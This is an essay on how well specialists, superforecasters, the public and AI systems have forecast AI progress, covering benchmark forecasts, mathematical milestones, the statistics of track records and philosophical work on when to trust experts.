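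A similar surprise came in spring 2026, while a survey was still open. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that AI can complete 80% of the time. This stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median specialist forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

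The specialists' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, and the measure had doubled in under three weeks. But the measure moves in jumps when METR adds a new model, so one jump in May can't show how wrong a forecast for December will be.

By then the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median specialist said 2030 and the public 2037. The institute had also asked panellists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the specialists' by 0.20, though the superforecasters still rated the impact slightly lower.

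LEAP's longer-range answers are harder to interpret. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slowest AI progress scenario panellists could choose was more optimistic than many forecasts made elsewhere. Panellists who expected slower progress had no good way to say so. The objection doesn't apply to questions with numerical answers.

### Thirty years early

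The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these in 2000. The median forecast was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

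Todd reports that AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI in November to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

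Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have thought 2026 was possible. If someone thinks the chance is the same every year, a median 30 years away means about 2.3% a year, so the typical researcher may have given what happened about a 4% chance of happening by September 2026.

LEAP's panellists answered a similar question in August and September 2025. The median specialist gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers. Todd, who is more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

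Many panellists who gave low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, a rate of 0.04 a year. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the specialists' median forecasts. A base rate is usually a good place to start, but this one came from a period when AI could not do serious mathematics, and the question was whether that period had ended.

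Some of the low forecasts reflected the terms of the question more than expectations about AI. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution appears in print, so some panellists thought the earlier dates almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Others read "substantially assist" very strictly. The medians may therefore understate how capable the panellists expected AI to be.

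The panellists also disagreed about whom to believe. Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. One specialist instead quoted the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that "we're very far away" from AI saying anything serious about them. The first solution came 20 months after the DeepMind prediction, about two months late.

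Both men had relevant expertise, the Clay president in the problems and DeepMind's head in the AI systems. Knowing how hard the problems were must have made the Clay president's view seem well founded, but it was little help in judging how fast AI was improving. DeepMind's head also knew about his company's unpublished work, which nobody could have learned about from the news.

### Todd's own mistakes

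Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that specialists had also underestimated it, but by less.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
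| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to look back at. But he is open about his own misses. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and the other two were much too low. He thinks his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. The underestimates were mainly about what AI could do and how much people would pay for it.

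One of the two reasons he gives for his errors is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. So he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length used to double every eight months but has lately doubled every four. In two years, it will be 8 hours on the old trend and 64 on the new one. A forecast halfway between them, in doublings, is about 23 hours. That will be far too low if the new trend continues and far too high if the old one returns. Todd's decision to split the difference was therefore not obviously a mistake, but it would be a mistake to give a range around 23 hours that left out 64.

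His other reason is that he misread percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% looks like a gain of two points, so an equal step from 10% seems to lead to 12%. Todd now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Since no score can double past 100%, a better version of the rule is that each step doubles the odds of solving a problem.

| Steps from now | Adding two points each time | Doubling the odds each time |
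|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 10% | 25% |
| 6 | 14% | 57% |
| 8 | 18% | 84% |

The two methods agree after one step, so someone using the wrong one can't tell yet. By the eighth step, one forecast is more than four times the other. Adding points gives forecasts that are too low on every new benchmark that starts near zero, as most hard ones do. It gives forecasts that are too high near the top, where the curve flattens.

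This mistake does not depend on how much someone knows about AI, and a person could correct it in an afternoon. Todd says he had fixed both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

### The people building it

Leaders of AI companies were the only group Todd found mostly too optimistic. He suggests that when they said six months, a listener should have expected six to 18. He calls this a small error, and it is compared with 30 years, but 18 months is still three times as long as promised.

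AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that collects the loudest public predictions about AI, gives a harsher count. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, the only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The failures include predictions that AI would write 90% of code, and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their loudness are a poor sample. The website also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as wrong, while Todd counts it as nearly right.

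A few outsiders have been almost as bold as the company leaders. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Todd reports that AI has since moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. Even this group underestimated revenue. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026 the gap was much wider, with Anthropic earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario.

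Company leaders see models months before the public does, and they gain when investors believe in fast progress. Either could explain why they expected more than everyone else. If they were only promoting their companies, though, their predicted dates should have been much less accurate.

### Bad luck, caution or enthusiasm

A single unforeseeable speed-up in AI could explain all the underestimates, if it pushed results on every benchmark above their forecasts at the same time. The FrontierMath forecasts fit this explanation well, because those made before the o3 announcement were much too low and those made after it were slightly too high.

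But bad luck alone is not a convincing explanation, because the misses recurred over several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH and other benchmarks. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on MATH. The forecasts of LEAP's specialists were too low in 2025, even though the earlier results were public by then.

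The pattern has exceptions, such as the AI Digest crowd's good forecasts for 2025, and it is fairly new. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and reports that at first glance they got the overall pace "just right". Muehlhauser (2016) examined past AI forecasts partly because of a common view that people had repeatedly overhyped the field. An outsider who corrected for that history would have lowered forecasts that were already too low.

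Caution is a better explanation for the superforecasters. They earned their title mostly on political questions with deadlines of a year or less, where the safest forecast is often that little will change. Predicting little change would have served them well on hydrogen and carbon capture, and badly on AI. However, the general public underestimated AI progress just as much, without any training in political forecasting. Superforecasters also aren't always more cautious than specialists. On LEAP, they expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of the sales of recently approved American drugs in 2040, while the specialists expected 25%. If caution was the problem, the spring 2026 survey suggests that superforecasters can unlearn it within a year.

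The specialists' advantage might come from enthusiasm instead of knowledge. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and in years when AI improves quickly, they will look well informed whether or not they are. Their forecasts for green technology support this suspicion, since those were too optimistic by a wider margin than the superforecasters' were.

Other evidence counts against the idea that enthusiasm or alarm drove the short-range forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the tournament participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025's benchmarks than people who expected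 it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

Enthusiasm also can't explain why specialists underestimated the pace of progress. The 1,000 researchers who forecast a famous proof in 2054 had chosen careers in AI, yet their date was later than those most of LEAP's economists and policy staff seem to have given a few months afterward, although the LEAP question was easier to satisfy. Working on AI every day may make its current failures more vivid than its rate of improvement.

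All these results come from years when AI was speeding up, so specialists would have made the same forecasts whether they understood the field or were just optimistic. A slowdown would show the difference, because specialists who understand the field should lower their forecasts before other people do.

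## How much a track record reveals

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate on its first 38 questions. With so few questions, it could easily have missed a real difference. A track record is a sample of someone's forecasts, so it has a margin of error, which is large for most people.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose two people answer the same questions, and one is really better by 0.02 in Brier score. That is a worthwhile advantage, like the difference between 0.20 and 0.18. But on any one question, the gap between their scores depends mostly on luck. Say it varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over *n* independent questions, the typical error in the average gap, known as the standard error, is 0.2/√*n*. By the usual 95% standard, a gap counts as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors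 wide. For a gap of 0.02, that takes

*n* = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384 questions.

With 384 questions, the better forecaster still has only a 50% chance of passing this test, because luck shrinks the observed gap as often as it widens it. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 785 questions. With 38 questions, the standard error is 0.032, which is larger than the forecaster's advantage.

A track record reveals much less if its questions are related. When the gaps on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, *n* questions count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 cuts 38 questions to about 8, and adding more such questions can never raise that above 10.

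| Questions answered | Chance the better forecaster is ahead (independent questions) | Same, with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 59% |
| 38 | 73% | 61% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% |
| 384 | 97.5% | 62% |

A listener who only has to choose between two people doesn't need 95% certainty, and 73% certainty is much better than a coin toss. But if all of a person's forecasts depend on one belief, such as that AI will improve quickly, a hundred questions are hardly more informative than ten.

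The US Senate elections of November 2026 produced a small record of this kind. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the company's forecasts for 16 races with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. (Alaska was still counting votes, but either result there would have left the superforecasters ahead.)

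The superforecasters and Polymarket favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket 43%. The Democrat won, but a loss would have cut the superforecasters' lead from 0.015 to about 0.004. The superforecasters had also been more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats in Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, who won too. If all four Democrats had lost in a national swing, Polymarket would have led by about 0.024.

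### Why leaders fall back

People at the top of a ranking have usually been both skilful and lucky, and their luck won't carry over to the next set of questions. Their later scores therefore tend to fall towards the average, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

How far they fall depends on how much forecasters really differ. Suppose true skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.02, and luck on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The share of a lead that will last, on average, is then

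0.02² / (0.02² + 0.2²/*n*) = *n* / (*n* + 100).

Someone who beats the average by 0.04 over 38 questions will probably beat it by only about 0.011 in the future. Someone with the same lead over 400 questions would probably go on to beat it by 0.032.

The best evidence on how long forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, including work by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that volunteers' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, so a volunteer two standard deviations better than average would typically be 1.3 standard deviations better a year later. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year.

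These two figures are less consistent than they seem. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that only about 27% of the top 2% stayed in the top 2%. One likely reason the reported figure is higher is that the project had put the superforecasters on teams together. Kokotajlo reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, so a superforecaster's second-year score probably reflected good teammates as well as personal skill.

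### Records, tests and CVs

Past accuracy still predicts future accuracy better than anything else does, according to Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, sorted more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill into five kinds, roughly from strongest to weakest:

1. past accuracy
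2. closeness to other people's forecasts
3. behaviour, such as how often someone updates a forecast
4. intelligence, thinking style and personality
5. expertise, which includes knowledge tests, CVs and people's own view of how much they know

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a 2018 tournament, showed how soon a track record becomes useful. Before it began, volunteers took tests of intelligence and thinking style, and a true-or-false quiz on current world politics. Together with age, sex and education, the results explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Education, intelligence and thinking style accounted for most of this, and the quiz for little. Of these measures, the quiz comes closest to measuring attention to the news, though it was not very reliable.

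Once 20 of the tournament's questions had answers, volunteers' records predicted their later accuracy better than the tests did. At first, the number of forecasts a person had made was the most useful part of the record, perhaps because people who keep revising a forecast are paying attention to the question. Past accuracy became the best single predictor only after about 40 questions.

If tournament organisers can wait for outcomes, Atanasov and Himmelstein advise them to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that will have answers within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. If they can't, a faster method that needs no outcomes is to score people by how close they come to the group's combined forecast. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups chosen this way, or even single forecasters, can come close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. Atanasov,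 Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock have also worked on finding skilled people sooner, in an article that Tetlock's *Vita* lists as *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*.

Scoring people by how close their forecasts are to the group's works badly when the whole group is wrong. Anyone who foresaw in 2022 how fast AI would improve would have looked like a poor forecaster until the results came in.

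### Easy questions and skipped ones

A forecaster can also get a good score by answering easy questions. In this example, the second forecaster is better at both easy and hard questions but has a much worse average.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80, scoring 0.06 | 20, scoring 0.24 | 0.096 |
| Second forecaster | 20, scoring 0.04 | 80, scoring 0.20 | 0.168 |

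Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* warns against comparing people who forecast sport or the weather, where data are plentiful, with people who forecast rare disasters. The simplest remedy is to compare two people only on questions they have both answered. Another is to compare each forecast's score with the average score on that question.

A track record also depends on when the forecasts were made, because most questions get easier as their deadlines approach. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. A comparison that ignored when forecasts were made could have hidden much of that difference.

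In the 2018 tournament, researchers scored volunteers on the first 80 questions in several ways to predict their accuracy on the rest. With a simple adjustment for difficulty, their model explained 34% of the differences between forecasters. When they also allowed for timing and for how well each question separates good forecasters from bad ones, it explained 57%. Listeners can therefore learn much more from a record if they know what the questions were and when the person answered them.

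People can also choose which questions to skip, which complicates any ranking. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, an AI system came 37th out of 551, but *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that only 51 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and that the system also ranked 37th among those 51.

Ranking people by their average score creates a different problem, because someone who answers few questions can rank high by luck. In a tournament for AI systems that Metaculus ran in spring 2026, one system answered only 51 of the 297 questions and had a top-five average, possibly by luck. Metaculus ranks entrants by total points instead, which put that system 41st.

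### Vague predictions and famous hits

Most public predictions can't count towards a track record, because nobody can tell whether they came true. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found this when it looked for old long-range forecasts to check. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was much better, because it could be proved wrong.

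The old forecasts also rarely came with a stated confidence, so nobody can check their calibration.

Pundits often owe their reputations to one spectacular success. Imagine 1,000 commentators who each make one bold prediction. Fifty of them have insight and are right 20% of the time, while the other 950 are guessing and are right 2% of the time. On average, 10 of the insightful commentators and 19 of the guessers will be right.

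A commentator with a hit therefore has about a one in three chance of being insightful, up from one in twenty, but their next bold prediction still has only about an 8% chance of coming true. The public is likely to expect far more, since it remembers the 29 who were right and has forgotten the other 971. Commentators who repeat the same prediction every year deserve even less credit when it finally comes true.

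### Other fields, longer horizons and faster change

Even a long and fair record covers only certain kinds of question. Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill is general. Kokotajlo notes that the Good Judgment Project's questions were quite varied, yet people who did well on some tended to do well on others. Atanasov and Himmelstein add that accurate forecasters also tend to be good at other quantitative and logical tasks. But nearly all the project's questions were about world politics, and superforecasters later did worse than specialists on questions about AI.

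A good overall record can also hide a weakness in one area. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Someone who wants a forecast in one of those areas should look at the record for that area, even though it will be shorter.

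A record on short-range questions is a weak guide to accuracy on long-range ones. Open Philanthropy points out that most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, so they provide little evidence about forecasts ten or more years ahead. In the existential risk tournament, short-run accuracy likewise had almost no link to people's views of long-run risk.

When the pace of change in a field shifts, a track record can mislead no matter how many forecasts it includes. Suppose two people forecast whether various changes will happen in a field within a year, and one always says 10% while the other always says 30%.

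| Forecaster | Brier score when 10% of changes happen | Brier score when 50% happen |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Always says 30% | 0.13 | 0.29 |

After a thousand questions from the slow period, the first forecaster's lead would be far too large to be luck, but a listener who relied on it would still trust the wrong person once the field sped up. The listener would also need to know how each forecaster had responded to earlier changes of pace. By spring 2026 superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI considerably, and that revision is a better sign for their next forecasts than their old scores on political questions.

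### AI forecasters and people

AI systems can answer thousands of questions in the time a person needs for a few dozen, so they should be able to build long records quickly. They now do about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, but it is much harder to establish who is ahead.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of AI forecasting. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally good, luck would produce a result at least this favourable to one side 41% of the time. Small samples make it likely that a test will fail to find a difference,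 so this result doesn't prove that the two are equal.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had collected the superforecasters' forecasts only once, in July 2024, and was comparing them with AI systems that had improved for two years since then. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and done little updating, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges that the age of its human data makes the comparison less reliable.

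Some of Good Judgment's own evidence is weaker. Good Judgment cites the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, when superforecasters gave an interest rate cut a 100% chance and the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut came, but one meeting can't show that such confidence was justified. Saying 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only about 0.006 when the event happens, and worsens it by 0.15 when it doesn't.

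Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems might be copying prediction markets. Forecasters can see a recent market price on about half of ForecastBench's questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this by comparing 527 sets of forecasts with the market price. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after correcting for the few that would look good by luck in so many tests.

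The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system, which beat the market by 0.022, and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.017. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, so the suspicion of copying applies to them as well as to the AI systems. Their result came from only 57 market questions, and the AI systems answered different ones. Based on the ranges Dominus gives, the margin of error on the gap between the two results is about 0.024, roughly five times the gap itself.

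Metaculus avoids several of these problems. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, which can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then compares the professionals, as a team, with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026 (*p* = 0.935).

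A *p*-value that high means the lead was less than a tenth of its standard error. The margin of error was therefore about six points either way, so either team could be several points better. If the professionals' true lead is 0.26 points, Metaculus would need nearly 600 times as many questions to confirm it. The improvement since 2025 is much clearer, because the margins of error for that year's second quarter and for spring 2026 don't overlap.

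People look slightly better when forecasters are ranked individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. With this many entrants, some will rank too high or too low by luck. Luck also affects rankings in the Metaculus Cup, where people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that the cup has only about fifty questions a season.

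Some people have still changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, he thought they were close. He now works with Preseen, but the Metaculus results support the same conclusion.

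AI track records have the same limits as human ones when the questions change. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success fades on other kinds. Some of these are conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can check the answer.

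Developers also keep replacing their models, so a track record may belong to a system that no longer exists. Making forecasts quickly helps build a record only if the questions will soon have answers. An AI system could make ten thousand forecasts in a day, but if they were about 2035, nobody could score them for years.

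## Combining close attention with past accuracy

Listeners often hear from one person who has followed the field for years but has a poor record or none, and another who has an excellent record on other subjects but knows little about this one. They can seldom compare the two on the same few hundred questions. Philosophers have mostly asked which of two disagreeing people to believe, while statisticians have looked for ways to use both people's judgments.

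### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice who can't judge a subject could still choose between two experts who disagree about it. He lists five things the novice might look at:

1. the experts' arguments
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. how other experts rate them, which includes their credentials
4. their interests and biases
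5. their track records

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from an argument without understanding it, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves objections standing. He trusts quick, smooth answers much less, since skilled debaters give those too. But people who follow a field closely have heard most of the objections before, so judging experts by how well they answer objections favours close followers whether or not they forecast well.

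Goldman also separates a field's primary questions, which are about the world, from its secondary questions, which are about the evidence and who believes what. Following a field's news and debates is an excellent way to learn about the secondary questions, but someone who knows them thoroughly may still be largely wrong about the primary ones. Goldman would call that person an expert only in a weak sense.

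Agreement among experts can be weak evidence. If a guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a novice is 70% sure that the first expert is right. If the second would agree 80% of the time whether the first is right or wrong, the novice should stay at 70%. If the second would agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when the first is wrong, the novice should go up to about 78%.

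An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot, because the field's members will vouch for one another.

Goldman thinks track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence", but a novice who can't judge the subject presumably can't mark the experts' answers either. He replies that some answers become obvious with time. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Forecasts are all like this, so outsiders can check them more easily than any other part of an expert's knowledge.

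Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally obtain an expert's track record. He suggests that once they have verified a few experts, they can also trust people those experts have trained or recommended. This seems reasonable for doctors and engineers, but doubtful for political forecasting, where a doctorate added little to the accuracy of people who already followed the news.

*Evaluating expertise*, an online essay, describes two ways of modelling an expert. A black box model uses only past accuracy, while a clear box model looks at how the expert reaches conclusions. A clear box model is useful when a track record is missing, or when it comes from other subjects and may not carry over.

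### People as thermometers

A black box model treats a person much like a measuring instrument. Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) asks whether people should treat their own beliefs as a listener might treat someone else's, as more or less reliable signs of the facts. White discusses, but does not fully endorse, a rule that a person's confidence in a conclusion should equal how reliable they expected to be beforehand. By reliability he means a propensity to be right. A track record is only evidence of this propensity, since even a good thermometer can have a run of bad readings.

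Listeners also have to combine a reading with what they already believed. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the formula for an instrument that says yes or no and is equally reliable in both cases. If the listener gave the event a probability *p* and the instrument is right with probability *r*, then after a "yes" the listener's probability should be

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

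When a follower who picks the right outcome 65% of the time predicts that an event will happen, the listener should put the probability at 65% if such events happen half the time, but at only 17% if they happen 10% of the time.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) starts with a listener who trusts a weather forecaster completely. If the forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, the listener should too. But if the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster says 5% without knowing this, the listener should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. Elga calls someone whom a listener treats this way a guru, a term Goldman uses differently. This approach suits an accurate person who knows little about a field. The listener should use the estimate that person would give after hearing the important facts, and can often get it by telling them those facts and asking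 again.

Elga thinks complete trust is rarely justified. For example, if a weather forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, a listener should conclude that she had gone mad. When trust is partial, he thinks people should set aside their own reasoning about the question and estimate how likely they would be to be right if they and the other person disagreed. If they then do disagree, they should be that confident in their own answer. Elga doesn't try to say how much trust any particular adviser deserves, but a track record can help people judge that.

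He argues for the rule by imagining two equally good judges who watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them assumes he is 70% likely to be right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, he will credit himself with about 70 correct calls and conclude that he is much the better judge, without checking any results. People who follow a field can make the same mistake with outsiders. Each time a generalist's forecast strikes them as naive, they may count it against the generalist before anyone knows the outcome.

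Elga's rule is less demanding than it looks. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions, she has grounds to think Beth is less likely to be right about abortion, even if she sets aside her own reasoning about it. Elga accepts this because otherwise people would have to give up most of their controversial opinions. But the same reasoning lets members of any camp rate outsiders as unreliable because they hold different views. Scored forecasts are valuable in such disputes because both camps can agree on the results.

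### Anton, Anna and the mushrooms

In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz use the example of an anaesthetist called Anton to show a troubling consequence of the rule that White discusses. Anton correctly works out that dose B is right for his patient. A cook then tells him, sincerely but falsely, that he has eaten mushrooms that leave doctors only 60% likely to choose the right dose. Under the rule, Anton should now be 60% confident in dose B. His colleague Anna hears the same story, but she has misread the same evidence and chosen dose A. She should be 60% confident in dose A, and by the rule she is no less reasonable than Anton.

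Sliwa and Horowitz object that this view leaves out what the evidence supports. They propose that both doctors should be 60% confident in dose B, because the evidence favours it.

Schoenfield (2014), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, criticizes both rules. The first makes rational belief too easy, since in a wide range of cases people need only match their confidence to their expected reliability, however badly they read the evidence. The second removes the reason for comparing people to thermometers. If a thermometer is right half the time and reads 53 degrees, a sensible person is 50% confident that it is 53 degrees, not 50% confident in whatever the temperature really is. Schoenfield suggests keeping the first rule as advice on how to reason, but not as an account of what the evidence supports. Ye (2023), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, also sees serious difficulties in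 the traditional view but defends the idea of matching confidence to reliability.

A listener who hears "B" from Anton and "A" from Anna, and can't read the medical evidence, can justifiably use the first rule, because their reliability is all the listener has to go on. The objection matters more to people who follow the field. A follower who lowers every 90% to 65% becomes better calibrated, but no better at reading the evidence.

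It is also easier to justify correcting someone else than correcting oneself, as Dawid's theorem implied. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* discusses a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that a lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning. Before take-off, she would have said that the state of her brain had no bearing on what the gauges showed about the fuel. Under the standard rules for updating, she should therefore keep her answer, which seems reckless. Ground control can treat her possible impairment as ordinary evidence about how far to trust her.

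### Reading 90% as 65%

Recalibration puts the thermometer view into practice. The follower who says 90% or 10% and leans the right way 65% of the time has a Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A listener who reads each 90% as 65%, and each 10% as 35%, scores

0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.2275.

This beats both. The follower's information was sound, and only the confidence was wrong.

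An approximate correction can still help. If the right figure is 65% and the listener uses *q*, the score worsens by (*q* − 0.65)², so any figure between 50% and 80% beats always saying 50%. A listener who estimates the figure from *n* independent forecasts loses about 0.2275/*n* on average to sampling error. Eleven forecasts are therefore enough to beat always saying 50% on average, while ranking two similar forecasters takes hundreds of forecasts.

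When someone's record is short, a listener should give some weight to how accurate people usually are. Suppose the listener expects a typical person's 90% forecasts to come true 80% of the time, and gives this expectation the weight of ten observed forecasts. If 13 of the follower's first 20 such forecasts came true, the listener should treat the next one as (8 + 13)/30, or 70%, likely to come true. If 130 of 200 came true, the listener should treat it as 66% likely.

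*Calibeating* gives a mathematical guarantee for this kind of relabelling. If a listener replaces each stated probability with the share of earlier forecasts at that probability that came true, the listener will in the long run score at least as well as the forecaster would have with no calibration error, whatever the sequence of events. But the guarantee applies to the average over the whole record, so the listener can still do badly for some time after a field changes.

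The new question also has to resemble the old ones. Treating the follower's 90% as 65% is right if about half the events in their record happened. For a rare kind of event, the listener should use the formula for instruments, which gave 17% when the base rate was 10%.

### Biases that end or reverse

Overconfidence usually lasts because most people don't keep the records that would reveal it. People notice directional bias more easily because their errors all point the same way, but it is harder to correct because it depends on what the field is doing as well as on the forecaster.

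One danger is correcting for the same bias twice. Schoenfield imagines a parent who gives their child an 80% chance of winning a dance competition, then learns that their estimates of their children's chances have always been 20 points too high. The parent should now say 60%. Schoenfield uses this example to argue against rules that would have the parent subtract another 20 points and say 40%.

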